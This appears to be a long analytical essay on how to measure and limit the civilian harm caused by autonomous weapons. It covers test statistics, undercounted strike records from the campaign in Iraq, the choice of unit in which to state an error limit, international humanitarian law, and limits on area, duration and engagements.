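For this type of error, exposure includes the time since the last proper check. In the Minab case, somebody could have corrected the entry at any time over about ten years. Suppose one military site in 1,000 passes into civilian use each year. On a list that nobody has properly checked for ten years, about one entry in 100 would be wrong. A campaign against 2,000 targets from that list would hit about 20 civilian sites. If officers had checked every entry within the past year, it would hit about two.

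With these invented numbers, an autonomous weapon that took its targets from the list would hit the same 20 sites even if its own f were zero. Working through the list faster doesn't change the share of bad entries, but it leaves less time for an analyst's doubts to reach someone who can remove a target.

### Drones on order

Governments are buying drones in numbers that would make much larger exposures possible. Ukraine's defence procurement agency has contracted 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in 2025, or four times as many, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Combat units had ordered over 590,000 more through Brave1's online marketplace by late October. Averre reports that the marketplace had delivered 774,000 items by November, but that figure includes all kinds of equipment.

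The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of the second contest in its Drone Dominance Program (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). At July's pace in Ukraine of about 14,500 missions a day, with one single-use drone per mission, 60,000 drones would last just over four days. Britain has pledged to send Ukraine a smaller number, more than 1,000 long-range strike drones, but each can search or strike much farther away.

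If software chose the targets for all 60,000 American drones and each drone examined ten non-targets, the software would make 600,000 decisions. At an f of 1 in 10,000, it would make 60 false-target attacks before the stock ran out. But we can't tell from a purchase order who will choose the targets, and drones flown by pilots don't add to the number of decisions made by autonomous software.

The number of drones an army owns therefore matters less than the share of missions it hands over to software. The next table applies that to Ukraine's July missions, again with ten non-targets per mission and an f of 1 in 10,000:

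| Share of missions where software chooses | Decisions on non-targets per month | False-target attacks per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44,900 | about 4 |
| 10% | 449,000 | about 45 |
| 100% | 4.5 million | about 450 |

That share could rise quickly. The Molniya is an ordinary model, and the computer that apparently made it autonomous costs a few hundred dollars, so an army could convert its existing drones. It also has strong reasons to do so. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets. Autonomous drones also don't need a radio link, which the enemy could jam.

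Allied armies are also beginning to train on the same data. Avengers Labs, a platform from the team behind DELTA, holds about five million labelled battlefield images, and Ukraine has opened it to Denmark's military AI centre and to 12 of the 92 British companies that applied. This should help weapons recognise real targets. But the categories Averre lists are tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones, whereas f depends on how well the software recognises tractors, ambulances and school buses. If the archive has few images of those, weapons from several countries could all be bad at recognising them.

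Kramer reports that some experts still argue for putting more AI into weapons, because a weapon that checks its target before striking, even imperfectly, is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb that falls on whatever is there. This is a fair point about shells, which don't check targets and so have no false-attack rate, but it applies less well to the war in Ukraine. If drones already carry out over 95 percent of Ukraine's strikes, software that chooses targets would mostly replace pilots who are also looking through a camera, and its f would have to be compared with theirs.

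## What tests and combat records can show in each unit

Judging whether software would attack fewer civilians than the pilots it replaces requires a failure rate for each. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks how anyone can compare AI and human targeting errors when statistics on the human ones are lacking. An army can test software before using it, and can study combat records afterwards for both software and people. Tests can produce millions of target decisions but include few real attacks. Combat records cover many real attacks, though often nobody has checked what was hit.

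### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a weapon carries out 3,000 engagements in trials and none is wrongful. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This chance drops to 5 percent when np is about 3, so a clean run gives a 95 percent upper limit:

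**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n**

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 engagements without a wrongful attack support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the weapon makes no more than 1 wrongful attack per 1,000 engagements. In the campaign with 1,600 correct attacks, such a weapon could still average one or two wrongful ones.

A government that wanted a 90 percent chance of none needed a false-attack rate of about 1 in 4 million. Showing that takes 12 million clean decisions on non-targets. At 100 objects an hour, the test would last 120,000 flight hours, or five months for 100 aircraft flying eight hours every day. If the flights resembled the campaign, the result would look like this in each unit:

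| Unit | Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target decision on a non-target | 12 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Hour of search | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Two-hour sortie | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Engagement | 48,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Whole campaign | 30 | 1 in 10 |

Every row is based on the same flights and the same limit, an expected total of 0.1 wrongful engagements per campaign. The test is so long because the tester has to fly the equivalent of 30 campaigns to show that nine campaigns in ten would have no wrongful engagement (last row).

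Such a test fails most weapons that should pass. A weapon with an f of 1 in 4 million would average three errors in 12 million decisions and have only a 5 percent chance of making none. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a weapon would need an f of about 1 in 114 million. A tester can reduce this problem by allowing one error and lengthening the test to 19 million decisions, which gives the same upper limit on f. But the tester has to choose that rule before the test starts, because extending a test until the results are good enough can pass a bad weapon.

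### Twelve million decisions that count as one million

Each engagement in a live trial uses up a munition and a target, but testers can study the software's decisions without using up either. Jacques suggests captive flight tests, in which an aircraft carries the sensor and recognition software but releases no weapon. In what he calls a non-commit mode, the software reports each object it would attack and keeps searching, so one flight can reveal several errors, whereas a live munition would have stopped at the first. Testers can also replay the recorded imagery through every new version of the software. Replays cost almost nothing, but once engineers have used the recordings to fix errors, a replay without errors is only weak evidence that the software will work in new places.

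Cheap decisions also look like more evidence than they are. On one sortie, the munition sees the same kind of farm in the same light from the same height. If it recognises the first tractor correctly, it'll probably recognise the next nineteen, and those nineteen add little. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in batches like this:

**effective number of decisions = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

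Here m is the number of decisions per sortie, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two decisions on the same sortie. ρ is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they are always both right or both wrong. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 10.95, so 12 million decisions count as about 1.1 million independent decisions.

The divisor has a simple meaning when errors are rare. If one decision on a sortie is wrong, each of the other 199 has about a 5 percent chance of being wrong too, so an error typically comes with about ten others. The table shows how quickly the evidence shrinks as ρ rises:

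| ρ | Errors on a sortie, given one | 12 million decisions count as | Upper limit on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 million | 1 in 4 million |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 0.05 | 11 | 1.1 million | 1 in 365,000 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 294,000 | 1 in 98,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. It matches Jacques's example, in which a false report by one munition raises the chance of a false report by a second from 10 to 14.5 percent. Both munitions in that example look at the same object, though, and the link between false reports on two different objects in one sortie could be stronger or weaker.

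A clean test can't reveal ρ, because it contains no errors to compare. One way round this is to rerun the recordings with a lower attack threshold to produce errors deliberately, then see how they cluster. Another is to count sorties. If sorties are independent, 60,000 clean ones support an upper limit of 1 in 20,000 on the chance that a sortie includes any wrongful engagement, whatever ρ is. Over a campaign of 2,000 sorties, the chance of any wrongful engagement is then at most about 10 percent. The per-sortie limit is enough for a single-use munition, but a reusable drone can make several wrongful engagements in one sortie. With ρ at 0.05, a bad sortie would include about 11, so the expected total for the campaign could be as high as 1.1 instead of 0.1.

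Testers could get more evidence from the same number of hours in the search area by flying shorter sorties over more places. If they flew ten times as many sorties, each a tenth as long and over a different place, m would fall to 20. At the same ρ, 12 million decisions would then count as about 6.2 million. Sixty thousand sorties over one training range would be much weaker evidence, because the sorties would resemble each other, as decisions within a sortie do. If the whole fleet shares a software fault that appears only in snow, flights over a desert range will not expose it.

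### From the test range to the field

Like the false-attack rates themselves, the upper limits for each type of object have to be weighted by how common that type is in the field, and a type that was rare in the test can then dominate the result. Suppose the 12 million clean decisions were mostly about farm clutter, and the campaign's 400,000 non-targets include far more buses. To keep the example simple, treat the decisions as independent:

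| Type of non-target | Clean decisions in the test | Upper limit on f | Number in the campaign | Wrongful engagements not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheds, haystacks, farm machines | 11.4 million | 1 in 3.8 million | 200,000 | 0.05 |
| Cars and trucks | 588,000 | 1 in 196,000 | 160,000 | 0.8 |
| Buses and ambulances | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 40,000 | 10 |

The pooled result, 1 in 4 million, implies an average of at most 0.1 wrongful engagements, but the same data can't rule out an average of ten from buses and ambulances alone. The software may be excellent at recognising buses, but the test included too few to show it. About 1.2 million error-free decisions on buses and ambulances, a tenth of the original test's size, would bring their limit down to 0.1, so the problem is mostly where the aircraft flew.

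### One air strike in five

In combat, a weapon meets the real mix of objects, but the army then has to find out what the weapon hit. A survey of air strikes in Iraq shows how hard that is, even though people chose all the targets. A US-led coalition had been bombing the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria since 2014 and publishing its own counts of civilian deaths. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) checked those counts on the ground.

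The two journalists chose three areas in northern Iraq that ISIS had held: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of Mosul. They visited all 103 sites that aircraft had struck in these areas while ISIS held them. They went door to door, interviewed hundreds of people, dug for bomb fragments and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes. They left out damage from demolitions and ground fighting, and verified each reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials. Because they started from damaged buildings rather than complaints, their sample also includes strikes that killed no civilians. Any failure rate has to include those strikes in its denominator.

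Iraq's own air force had bombed the same areas. Air Force analysts at the coalition's base in Qatar compared the sites with their strike log and classified a site as a probable coalition strike if the log had one within 50 metres:

| Distance to a logged coalition strike | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
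| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |
| Any distance, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | About 1 in 5 | 75 |

The last total comes from Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the two journalists. The coalition's data showed that 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq killed civilians, or about 1 in 157. The rate the journalists found on the ground was 31 times as high.

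With only six out of 30, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent, and even 8 percent is 12 times the official rate. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that range suggests, because strikes on one town resemble each other, as decisions on one sortie do. In central Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, so the rate in the other two areas together must have been nearer one in eight. Khan and Gopal consider their estimate conservative because it leaves out western Mosul and everything after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the authority to call in strikes.

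The one-in-five figure also mixes two kinds of harm. In about a third of the strikes that killed civilians, the victims appear to have died near a real ISIS target. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no such target nearby, and many of those strikes seem to have been based on poor or outdated intelligence. Only the strikes with no apparent target resemble wrongful engagements, so the comparable rate is roughly one strike in ten. The rate would be lower if some real targets left no trace.

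### Missed deaths and a diluted denominator

The 31-fold gap could mean that the coalition failed to identify most of its strikes that killed civilians, or that its 14,000 strikes included many that were very unlikely to kill any. CJTF-OIR (2017), the coalition's headquarters, counts ground artillery as well as air strikes, and its total presumably includes many strikes on open country. Khan and Gopal excluded artillery and surveyed only built-up areas.

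Qaiyara offers a way to separate the two explanations. Khan told Airwars that the coalition had listed about 450 strikes "near Qayyarah", meaning the whole district, and had acknowledged one deadly one after changing a second from a death to an injury. It had acknowledged none of the deaths in the survey, so those strikes are additional:

| Calculation for Qaiyara | Deadly strikes | All strikes | Rate |
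|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 1 | About 450 | 1 in 450 |
| Official count plus the survey's deadly strikes | 14 | About 450 | 1 in 32 |
| Survey of the town centre only | 13 | 40 | 1 in 3 |

Adding the missing deadly strikes raises the rate 14-fold, and switching from the district to the town centre raises it about tenfold again. This split is rough because it assumes that the coalition carried out all 13 of the survey's deadly strikes. If the coalition carried out only 30 in 103 strikes, as in the strictest match with the log, it would account for about four of the 13, and adding the missing strikes would raise the rate only fivefold. But nobody surveyed the hundreds of strikes outside the centre, and any unrecorded deaths there would put the official numerator even further below the true figure.

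The rule of three gives a similar answer for the whole sample. The coalition had acknowledged none of the 15 deadly strikes within 600 metres of a logged strike, so it was probably acknowledging at most about one in five (3/15). If that rate held across Iraq, missed deaths account for a factor of at least five in the gap, and the denominator accounts for a factor of at most about six.

The difference in denominators can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the two rates. If the 89 acknowledged deadly strikes were the only ones, and one in five strikes in built-up areas was deadly, then only about 445 of the 14,000 strikes could have hit such areas. The coalition listed about that many strikes for Qaiyara's district alone.

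### Errors recorded as successes

On 20 September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed two houses in Mosul, and the coalition posted a video of the strike that it said showed the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The houses belonged to Basim Razzo and his brother. The attack killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Before the strike, a drone had filmed the property for 95 minutes in total, and analysts judged footage of men opening a gate to be consistent with an ISIS headquarters.

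The coalition's internal assessment found the report of civilian deaths credible within six weeks, after a relative had written about the case in the New York Times. But the coalition left the deaths out of its public count, which a spokesman attributed to "an administrative oversight". When Khan and Gopal asked about the strike a year later, a press officer replied that the log had nothing for that date. Until the coalition confirmed the strike in December 2016, its public record counted it as a success rather than an error.

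Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on world politics, summarises an analysis by Larry Lewis that explains why US counts of civilian casualties are lower than those of outside groups. Irregular fighters are hard to tell from civilians, so the military misidentifies some people, and it checks the damage from the air instead of on the ground. If analysts watching a drone's video mistake a family for fighters before a strike, they will probably count dead fighters afterwards. An autonomous weapon would have the same problem, because if its software mistakes a bus for a tank, its log will record a destroyed tank.

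Gaps in the log can hide further errors. The coalition often rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no record of a strike at that time and place. Khan and Gopal found a coalition video of a direct hit on Qaiyara's water plant, but the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres away. A spokesman explained a similar mismatch at a bridge by saying that the coalition had made several strikes within an hour but included only one in the official log. A missing strike makes the denominator slightly too small and also gives investigators a reason to dismiss a genuine report. When errors are few, dismissing a genuine report changes the error rate much more than the smaller denominator does.

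If investigators detect only a share d of wrongful engagements, the record understates the rate by that factor, so:

**true rate = recorded rate / d**

In the campaign with 1,640 engagements, 40 were wrongful. If d is 10 percent, the record lists four wrongful engagements and 1,636 successes. The recorded rate of wrongful engagements is then 0.24 percent instead of 2.4 percent, and an analyst who divided four by the 400,000 non-targets would get an f of 1 in 100,000. The weapon would appear to meet an allowance of four wrongful engagements per campaign, although it made 40.

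The same correction applies to the rule of three. With no recorded failures in n engagements, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(nd), where d is the share of wrongful engagements that investigators would have found. If they would have found one in ten, 3,000 engagements with no recorded failures support an upper limit of only 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

### The coalition's reply and later counts

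Shortly before the survey appeared, the coalition's former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, wrote that reports of civilian casualties were vastly inflated. He argued that critics couldn't make the detailed assessments the coalition did and often relied on scant information from questionable sources. Some reports are false, and the formula can account for them. If a share v of the recorded errors are real, the true rate is the recorded rate multiplied by v/d.

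But Townsend's objection applies to counts compiled from a distance, and Khan and Gopal had visited every site. More than a month before publication, they sent the coalition the names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for the deaths within 360 metres of a logged strike. Three weeks after publication, Airwars reported that the coalition had still not responded publicly. A coalition spokesman had earlier conceded that its counts were conservative, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

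The official rate has since risen:

| Count | Strikes | Incidents of civilian harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, Iraq only, in the 2017 survey article | Over 14,000 | 89 | 1 in 157 |
| Coalition, Iraq and Syria, to December 2017 | 28,783 | 220 | 1 in 131 |
| Coalition, whole campaign | 34,790 | 342 | 1 in 102 |
| Airwars, whole campaign | 34,790 | 1,538 | 1 in 23 |

The second row is from CJTF-OIR (2022), which gives 1,820 reports of possible civilian casualties for that period. The last two rows are from Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*. They have the same denominator, so they differ by a factor of about four and a half only because their numerators differ.

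Some of the rise came from reviews of old cases. In June 2018, CJTF-OIR accepted a media report about a strike near Qaiyara in August 2016. Earlier in the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. reconsiders its responsibility for civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria*, analysts had noticed anomalies in the data and re-examined 396 reports, and the official toll rose to 352 deaths. The New York Times later revealed that the military had kept from the public a 2019 bombing in Syria that killed dozens of civilians.

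Airwars also misses deaths, because it works mainly from local reports. Khan found at least two certain matches between its lists and the 13 strikes in the survey of central Qaiyara that had killed civilians. If there were only two, then d, the share of deadly strikes that Airwars lists, was 15 percent, and dividing by it gives a corrected rate for the whole campaign of about 1 in 3.5. With only 13 cases, though, d could be anywhere from 2 to 45 percent. At 45 percent the corrected rate is 1 in 10, and at 2 percent there would be more deadly incidents than strikes.

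A newer official count has the opposite gap. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), finds that three US strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians. It doesn't give the number of strikes in that campaign, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, and investigators were still assessing 15 other incidents. *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitoring group that counted at least 238 dead.

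The Department of War attributes such differences partly to planning data and intelligence that outside groups lack. That information helps it determine whose bomb fell where, but is less help in determining who was in the building. The same report adds eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018, after an assessment that did include site visits and interviews, so a record can still be incomplete after eight years.

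Recorded failure rates can also fall without strikes becoming more accurate. The Associated Press's *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen in 2025, Pentagon finds* (2026) mentions that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is said to have sharply cut the size of an office that works to reduce civilian harm. If fewer staff means fewer investigations, d will fall, and so will the recorded failure rate.

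An army could avoid guessing at d by choosing engagements at random and investigating each one thoroughly, including those logged as successes. If investigators who miss nothing visited 300 sites and found no wrongful engagement, the upper limit on the rate of wrongful engagements would be 1 in 100, the same as from 3,000 engagements with a d of 10 percent. An army using autonomous weapons could also calculate the rate per target decision, which no air force can do for its pilots, because the software can record every object it examined and left alone. The army would scale up the investigators' count of wrongful engagements to the whole campaign and divide it by the logged number of non-targets.

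## Which unit to write a limit in

An army that has measured its weapons' failure rate still needs a limit to compare it with. Bo finds that states neither agree on nor clearly understand how accurate an autonomous weapon has to be. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on these weapons sets no numerical limit.

Whoever writes a limit also has to choose its unit, which determines what can go wrong without breaching it. The campaign of 2,000 two-hour sorties, with 40 wrongful engagements and 1,600 correct ones, can serve as a test. Each row below changes one thing about that campaign and leaves the software alone:

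| Change | Per decision on a non-target | Per engagement | Per sortie | Per hour | Campaign total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 40 |
| A tenth as many tanks | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 40 |
| Ten times as many civilian vehicles | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 400 |
| Flights twice as long | 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 | 80 |
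| Twice as many sorties | 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 80 |

None of these changes would breach a limit per decision, and only a limit on the total would catch the extra sorties.

### What each unit catches and misses

**Per engagement.** Courts examine individual engagements, and newspapers report them. Each has a place, a time and often victims, and investigators can visit the site. A limit per engagement is also strictest where the weapon is least useful. In the campaign that moved from desert to farmland to a town, the wrongful share of engagements was 0.1 percent in the desert, 4 percent in the farmland and 74 percent in the town. A limit of 5 percent would have allowed the drones in the desert and farmland but kept them out of the town.

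But the rate depends on the target share, so a military can meet the limit without protecting anyone. If the air force sent its drones against another 1,640 easy targets, such as tanks parked in open desert, the wrongful share would drop from 2.4 to 1.2 percent, but there would still be 40 wrongful engagements. Engagements also differ greatly in how much harm they do. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, an error that CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) attributes to overloaded commanders. That would count as one wrongful engagement, the same as a missile hitting an empty bus.

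The false-attack rate f, measured **per target decision**, comes closest to describing the weapon itself. It is the natural unit for buying weapons because a manufacturer can promise it in a contract, testers can measure it on recorded imagery without firing anything, and it doesn't change when real targets leave the area. In April 2026, ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require a standard document before any contract award, listing an AI system's test results, training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. A false-attack rate for each type of non-target would fit well in that document.

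The main failing of f is that it doesn't show the total number of wrongful engagements. An f of 1 in 10,000 could mean four wrongful engagements or 4,000, and it stays the same if the army buys ten times as many drones. A limit on f would also have to specify which types of object count, or a manufacturer could meet it by counting objects such as hay bales.

A limit per sortie uses the unit that planners approve, and they can lower the risk of each sortie with a stricter threshold, a shorter flight or a search over emptier ground. But the rate depends on the place as well as the weapon. In the three-phase campaign it was 140 times as high over the town as over the desert, so a sensible manufacturer would not guarantee it without knowing where the buyer meant to fly. An army could also meet the limit by splitting its flights into shorter ones. Replacing each two-hour flight with four half-hour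 flights would lower the rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 but leave the total at 40.

An air force can't evade an hourly limit by making flights shorter. The hour also suits a weapon that circles for a long time above a road where new vehicles keep arriving, and a planner can multiply an hourly rate by the hours a fleet will fly to estimate a campaign total. But an hour over empty desert counts as much as an hour over a market. The three-phase campaign averaged one wrongful engagement every 31 hours, which combines one every 1,000 hours over the desert with one every seven hours over the town. An air force could lower the average rate by adding a few thousand hours of desert patrols.

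Only a total **per campaign** measures the harm. People in the town care how many cars the drones hit, and knowing that the drones examined 224,000 objects does not comfort them. However, no designer controls the total, and commanders control only part of it, because the enemy also influences how long a war lasts and where the fighting happens. Nobody knows the total until the campaign ends, and often not even then. Officers may also treat a limit on the total as permission to cause harm until their army reaches it.

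A government can avoid some of these weaknesses by starting with the total it could accept and deriving from it an f for the weapon and a limit per sortie or per hour for each district. The manufacturer would then be accountable for f and the commander for the limit in each district.

### What counts as one attack

Lawyers use the attack as their unit, which doesn't exactly match any of these five. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with most of the written rules on targeting, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. They must not launch it if they expect harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call it off if the target turns out to be protected.

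The treaty doesn't define how much fighting counts as one attack. When Britain, Germany and several other states ratified it, they declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not in isolated parts. They can therefore justify a raid that achieves little on its own by citing its contribution to a larger operation. But the declarations cover only the weighing of advantage against expected harm, not the duty to verify targets, so an air force can't excuse an attack on a bus by pointing to the tanks it destroyed the same afternoon.

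One attack can include many engagements. CNAS describes the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each warhead selects its own vehicle. This can reasonably be called one attack because a person chose the group and could judge it beforehand. The chair of the Geneva talks made a similar distinction in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. He separated a "specific group of targets", which the people planning the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice.

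When a drone spends two hours looking for any tank in a district, the sortie is much harder to call one attack. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty's article on reviewing new weapons, argues that people must apply their judgement to individual attacks. If a whole sortie could count as a single attack, one decision at launch would cover every vehicle the drone went on to hit, and more vehicles each time engineers extended its range.

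Turkey stated a more permissive view at the September talks. It does not accept that human judgement and control require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The two positions are compatible for short flights over small areas, because a person who knows what is in the area can judge an attack in advance. They diverge as the area and flight time grow.

### Whether the law can tolerate an error rate

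Article 51 of the protocol, which Lundgren and Wood quote, prohibits attackers from using a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The article contains no percentage. Bo asks whether an autonomous weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50 percent or only at 70 percent, and finds wide disagreement.

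One answer is that a tolerated failure rate is compatible with the law, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions but not to be infallible. Every weapon fails sometimes, and governments have set failure rates for fuzes and submunitions for decades. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, gives the example of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it has committed no crime if he had no reason to suspect the fault. Heller thinks an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers.

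The argument against using a rate is that it describes many attacks together, whereas the duty to verify applies to each one. Bo cites the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who thinks that being right 99.9 percent of the time isn't good enough if a military can't explain how its system applies the law in the remaining cases. Bo also argues that recognising an object is only part of the task, since someone has to judge from the context whether attacking it is lawful.

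The protocol's rule on doubt supports this second answer. Attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and a similar presumption protects objects such as homes and schools. The false-attack rate doesn't measure that doubt. In the earlier example where one object in 1,000 was a real target, a weapon with an f of 1 in 10,000 still got one attack in ten wrong. A commander who knew this would have some reason to doubt every attack the weapon made there. The relevant rate for the legal duty is therefore the error rate per engagement in the place where the attack happens.

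The Geneva group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would also make lawfulness depend on where a weapon is used. It would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". The same drones might be lawful over the desert, where 0.1 percent of their attacks are wrongful, and unlawful over the town, where 74 percent are.

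Both answers are compatible if a limit is a condition for launching the weapon and never a defence for a particular attack. Stating the rate may even make some attacks easier to prosecute. Bo expects criminal cases to depend increasingly on whether the user could foresee the risk of harm to protected people. If a staff officer had told the commander that three in four attacks over the town would be wrongful, the commander could hardly call the result an accident.

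### Half the error rate and ten times the attacks

People are likely to compare any tolerated rate with that of human crews. Heller expects autonomous weapons to choose targets more accurately than soldiers, because fear, anger and cognitive biases don't affect them. According to CNAS, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentified targets, and people made most of those errors.

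Suppose software halved the casualties from misidentification and changed nothing else. Total civilian casualties would fall by a quarter, as long as the army did not carry out more strikes.

More strikes can outweigh better accuracy, as they did when the air force tripled its sorties after a software update. Suppose human crews carry out 100 engagements in a month, and four are wrongful. If autonomous drones have half that error rate, 2 percent, but carry out 1,000 engagements in a month, 20 are wrongful, five times as many as with human crews.

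Defenders of the drones can reply that many of the 900 additional attacks would have happened anyway, with less accurate weapons. The best precedent is the shift to guided weapons. According to CNAS, half of the bombs US aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their target, so commanders massed up to 1,000 bombers over one target to be reasonably sure of hitting it. Guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet or less, so an attacker can use far fewer weapons per target, with smaller warheads.

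How far the reply succeeds depends on how much other fire the drones replace. In the next table, each drone attack that replaces artillery replaces one artillery strike, and 5 percent of those strikes would have harmed civilians:

| Additional drone attacks that replace artillery | Harmful attacks by crews and artillery | Harmful attacks by drones |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 900 | 4 | 20 |
| 300 | 19 | 20 |
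| All 900 | 49 | 20 |

With these numbers, the drones reduce harm once they replace artillery in a little over a third of the additional attacks. The reply is right to compare total harm, but it depends on the drones replacing artillery. An army with plenty of cheap drones may instead use them to attack vehicles it would never have shelled.

The comparison also needs to count more than wrongful engagements, because artillery aimed at a real target can kill people nearby whom a guided drone might spare. A fair test would count all the civilians harmed by each method, for the same military result in the same kind of place.

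Bo objects to comparing people with machines at all. Armies increasingly choose targets with people and software working together, so a single wrong attack may involve a data labeller, an algorithm and an officer who trusted it. This is another reason to compare totals, because nobody then has to decide which deaths to attribute to the machine. An army could compare the total for a unit that uses the software with the total for a similar unit that doesn't.

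### Limits on area, time and targets

A government that can't verify an error rate can still limit how many chances the weapon has to make an error. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out autonomously. The draft also provides for a defined perimeter, and for weapons that people can deactivate in time or that disable themselves. It gives no figures for any of these.

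The group continued to revise this part of the text in 2026. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said part of the passage on control measures was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that report called for limits on target types, duration and the scope of operations. This list doesn't include an explicit cap on the number of engagements, which is therefore the least firmly established of the four limits.

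The 128 states parties to the weapons convention agreed on the final set of elements on 4 September (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). None of the elements is binding. Channel NewsAsia (2026) attributes the weak outcome of the November review conference to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

The ICRC (2026) urged the group to keep the existing elements and add both a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Since 2021, it has also recommended limits on duration, area and scale.

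The Pentagon has rejected a weapon because of its exposure. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the LOCAAS, a munition that could search 62 square miles (about 160 km²) for mobile missile launchers. It did well in tests, but CNAS reports that defence leaders never fielded it because they considered the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew.

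The CBU-105, which the Pentagon did field, scatters its warheads over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, or 0.07 km². Suppose both weapons had an f of 1 in 10,000 and searched ground with two non-targets per square kilometre, as in the farmland example. The chance of a false-target attack would be about 3 percent for one LOCAAS searching its whole area and about 1 in 70,000 for one CBU-105.

Limiting the type of target can work just as well when no civilian object resembles the target. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, a US Navy mine from 1979 that sat on the ocean floor and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not target surface ships, and there were no civilian objects underwater for it to attack. The main remaining risk was to friendly submarines, whose crews knew where the minefields were. Restricting a drone to tanks achieves less, because it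 could mistake tractors and trucks on the same roads for tanks.

These limits apply to each activation, so an army can offset them by activating more weapons. If it halves the area each munition may search and launches twice as many, it examines the same number of non-targets and should expect the same number of wrongful engagements. Smaller areas and shorter flights still have some value, because the crew will know more about what is in the area and the information will be more recent.

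### One engagement per activation

Suppose each reusable drone in the campaign carries four missiles, and a new rule allows one engagement per activation. A drone that has attacked something must stop and return, and a person decides whether to launch it again. If tanks and false targets turn up at random during the flight, the average search falls from two hours to 82 minutes.

The third row below supposes that the fleet-wide fault described earlier has raised f to 1 in 200 in every drone. The last row supposes that 50 drones attack the wrong thing with every missile they are allowed to fire:

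| | Up to four engagements | One engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attacks in 2,000 sorties | about 1,600 | about 1,090 |
| Wrongful engagements in 2,000 sorties | 40 | 27 |
| Wrongful engagements with the fault in every drone | about 1,940 | about 930 |
| Most wrongful engagements from one launch of 50 drones | 200 | 50 |

The cap reduces both wrongful engagements and correct attacks by about a third. An air force that still wanted 1,600 correct attacks would have to fly about 2,930 sorties. The drones would then search for 4,000 hours, as before, and the expected total of wrongful engagements would return to 40. To keep the total lower, the government would also have to limit the number of activations.

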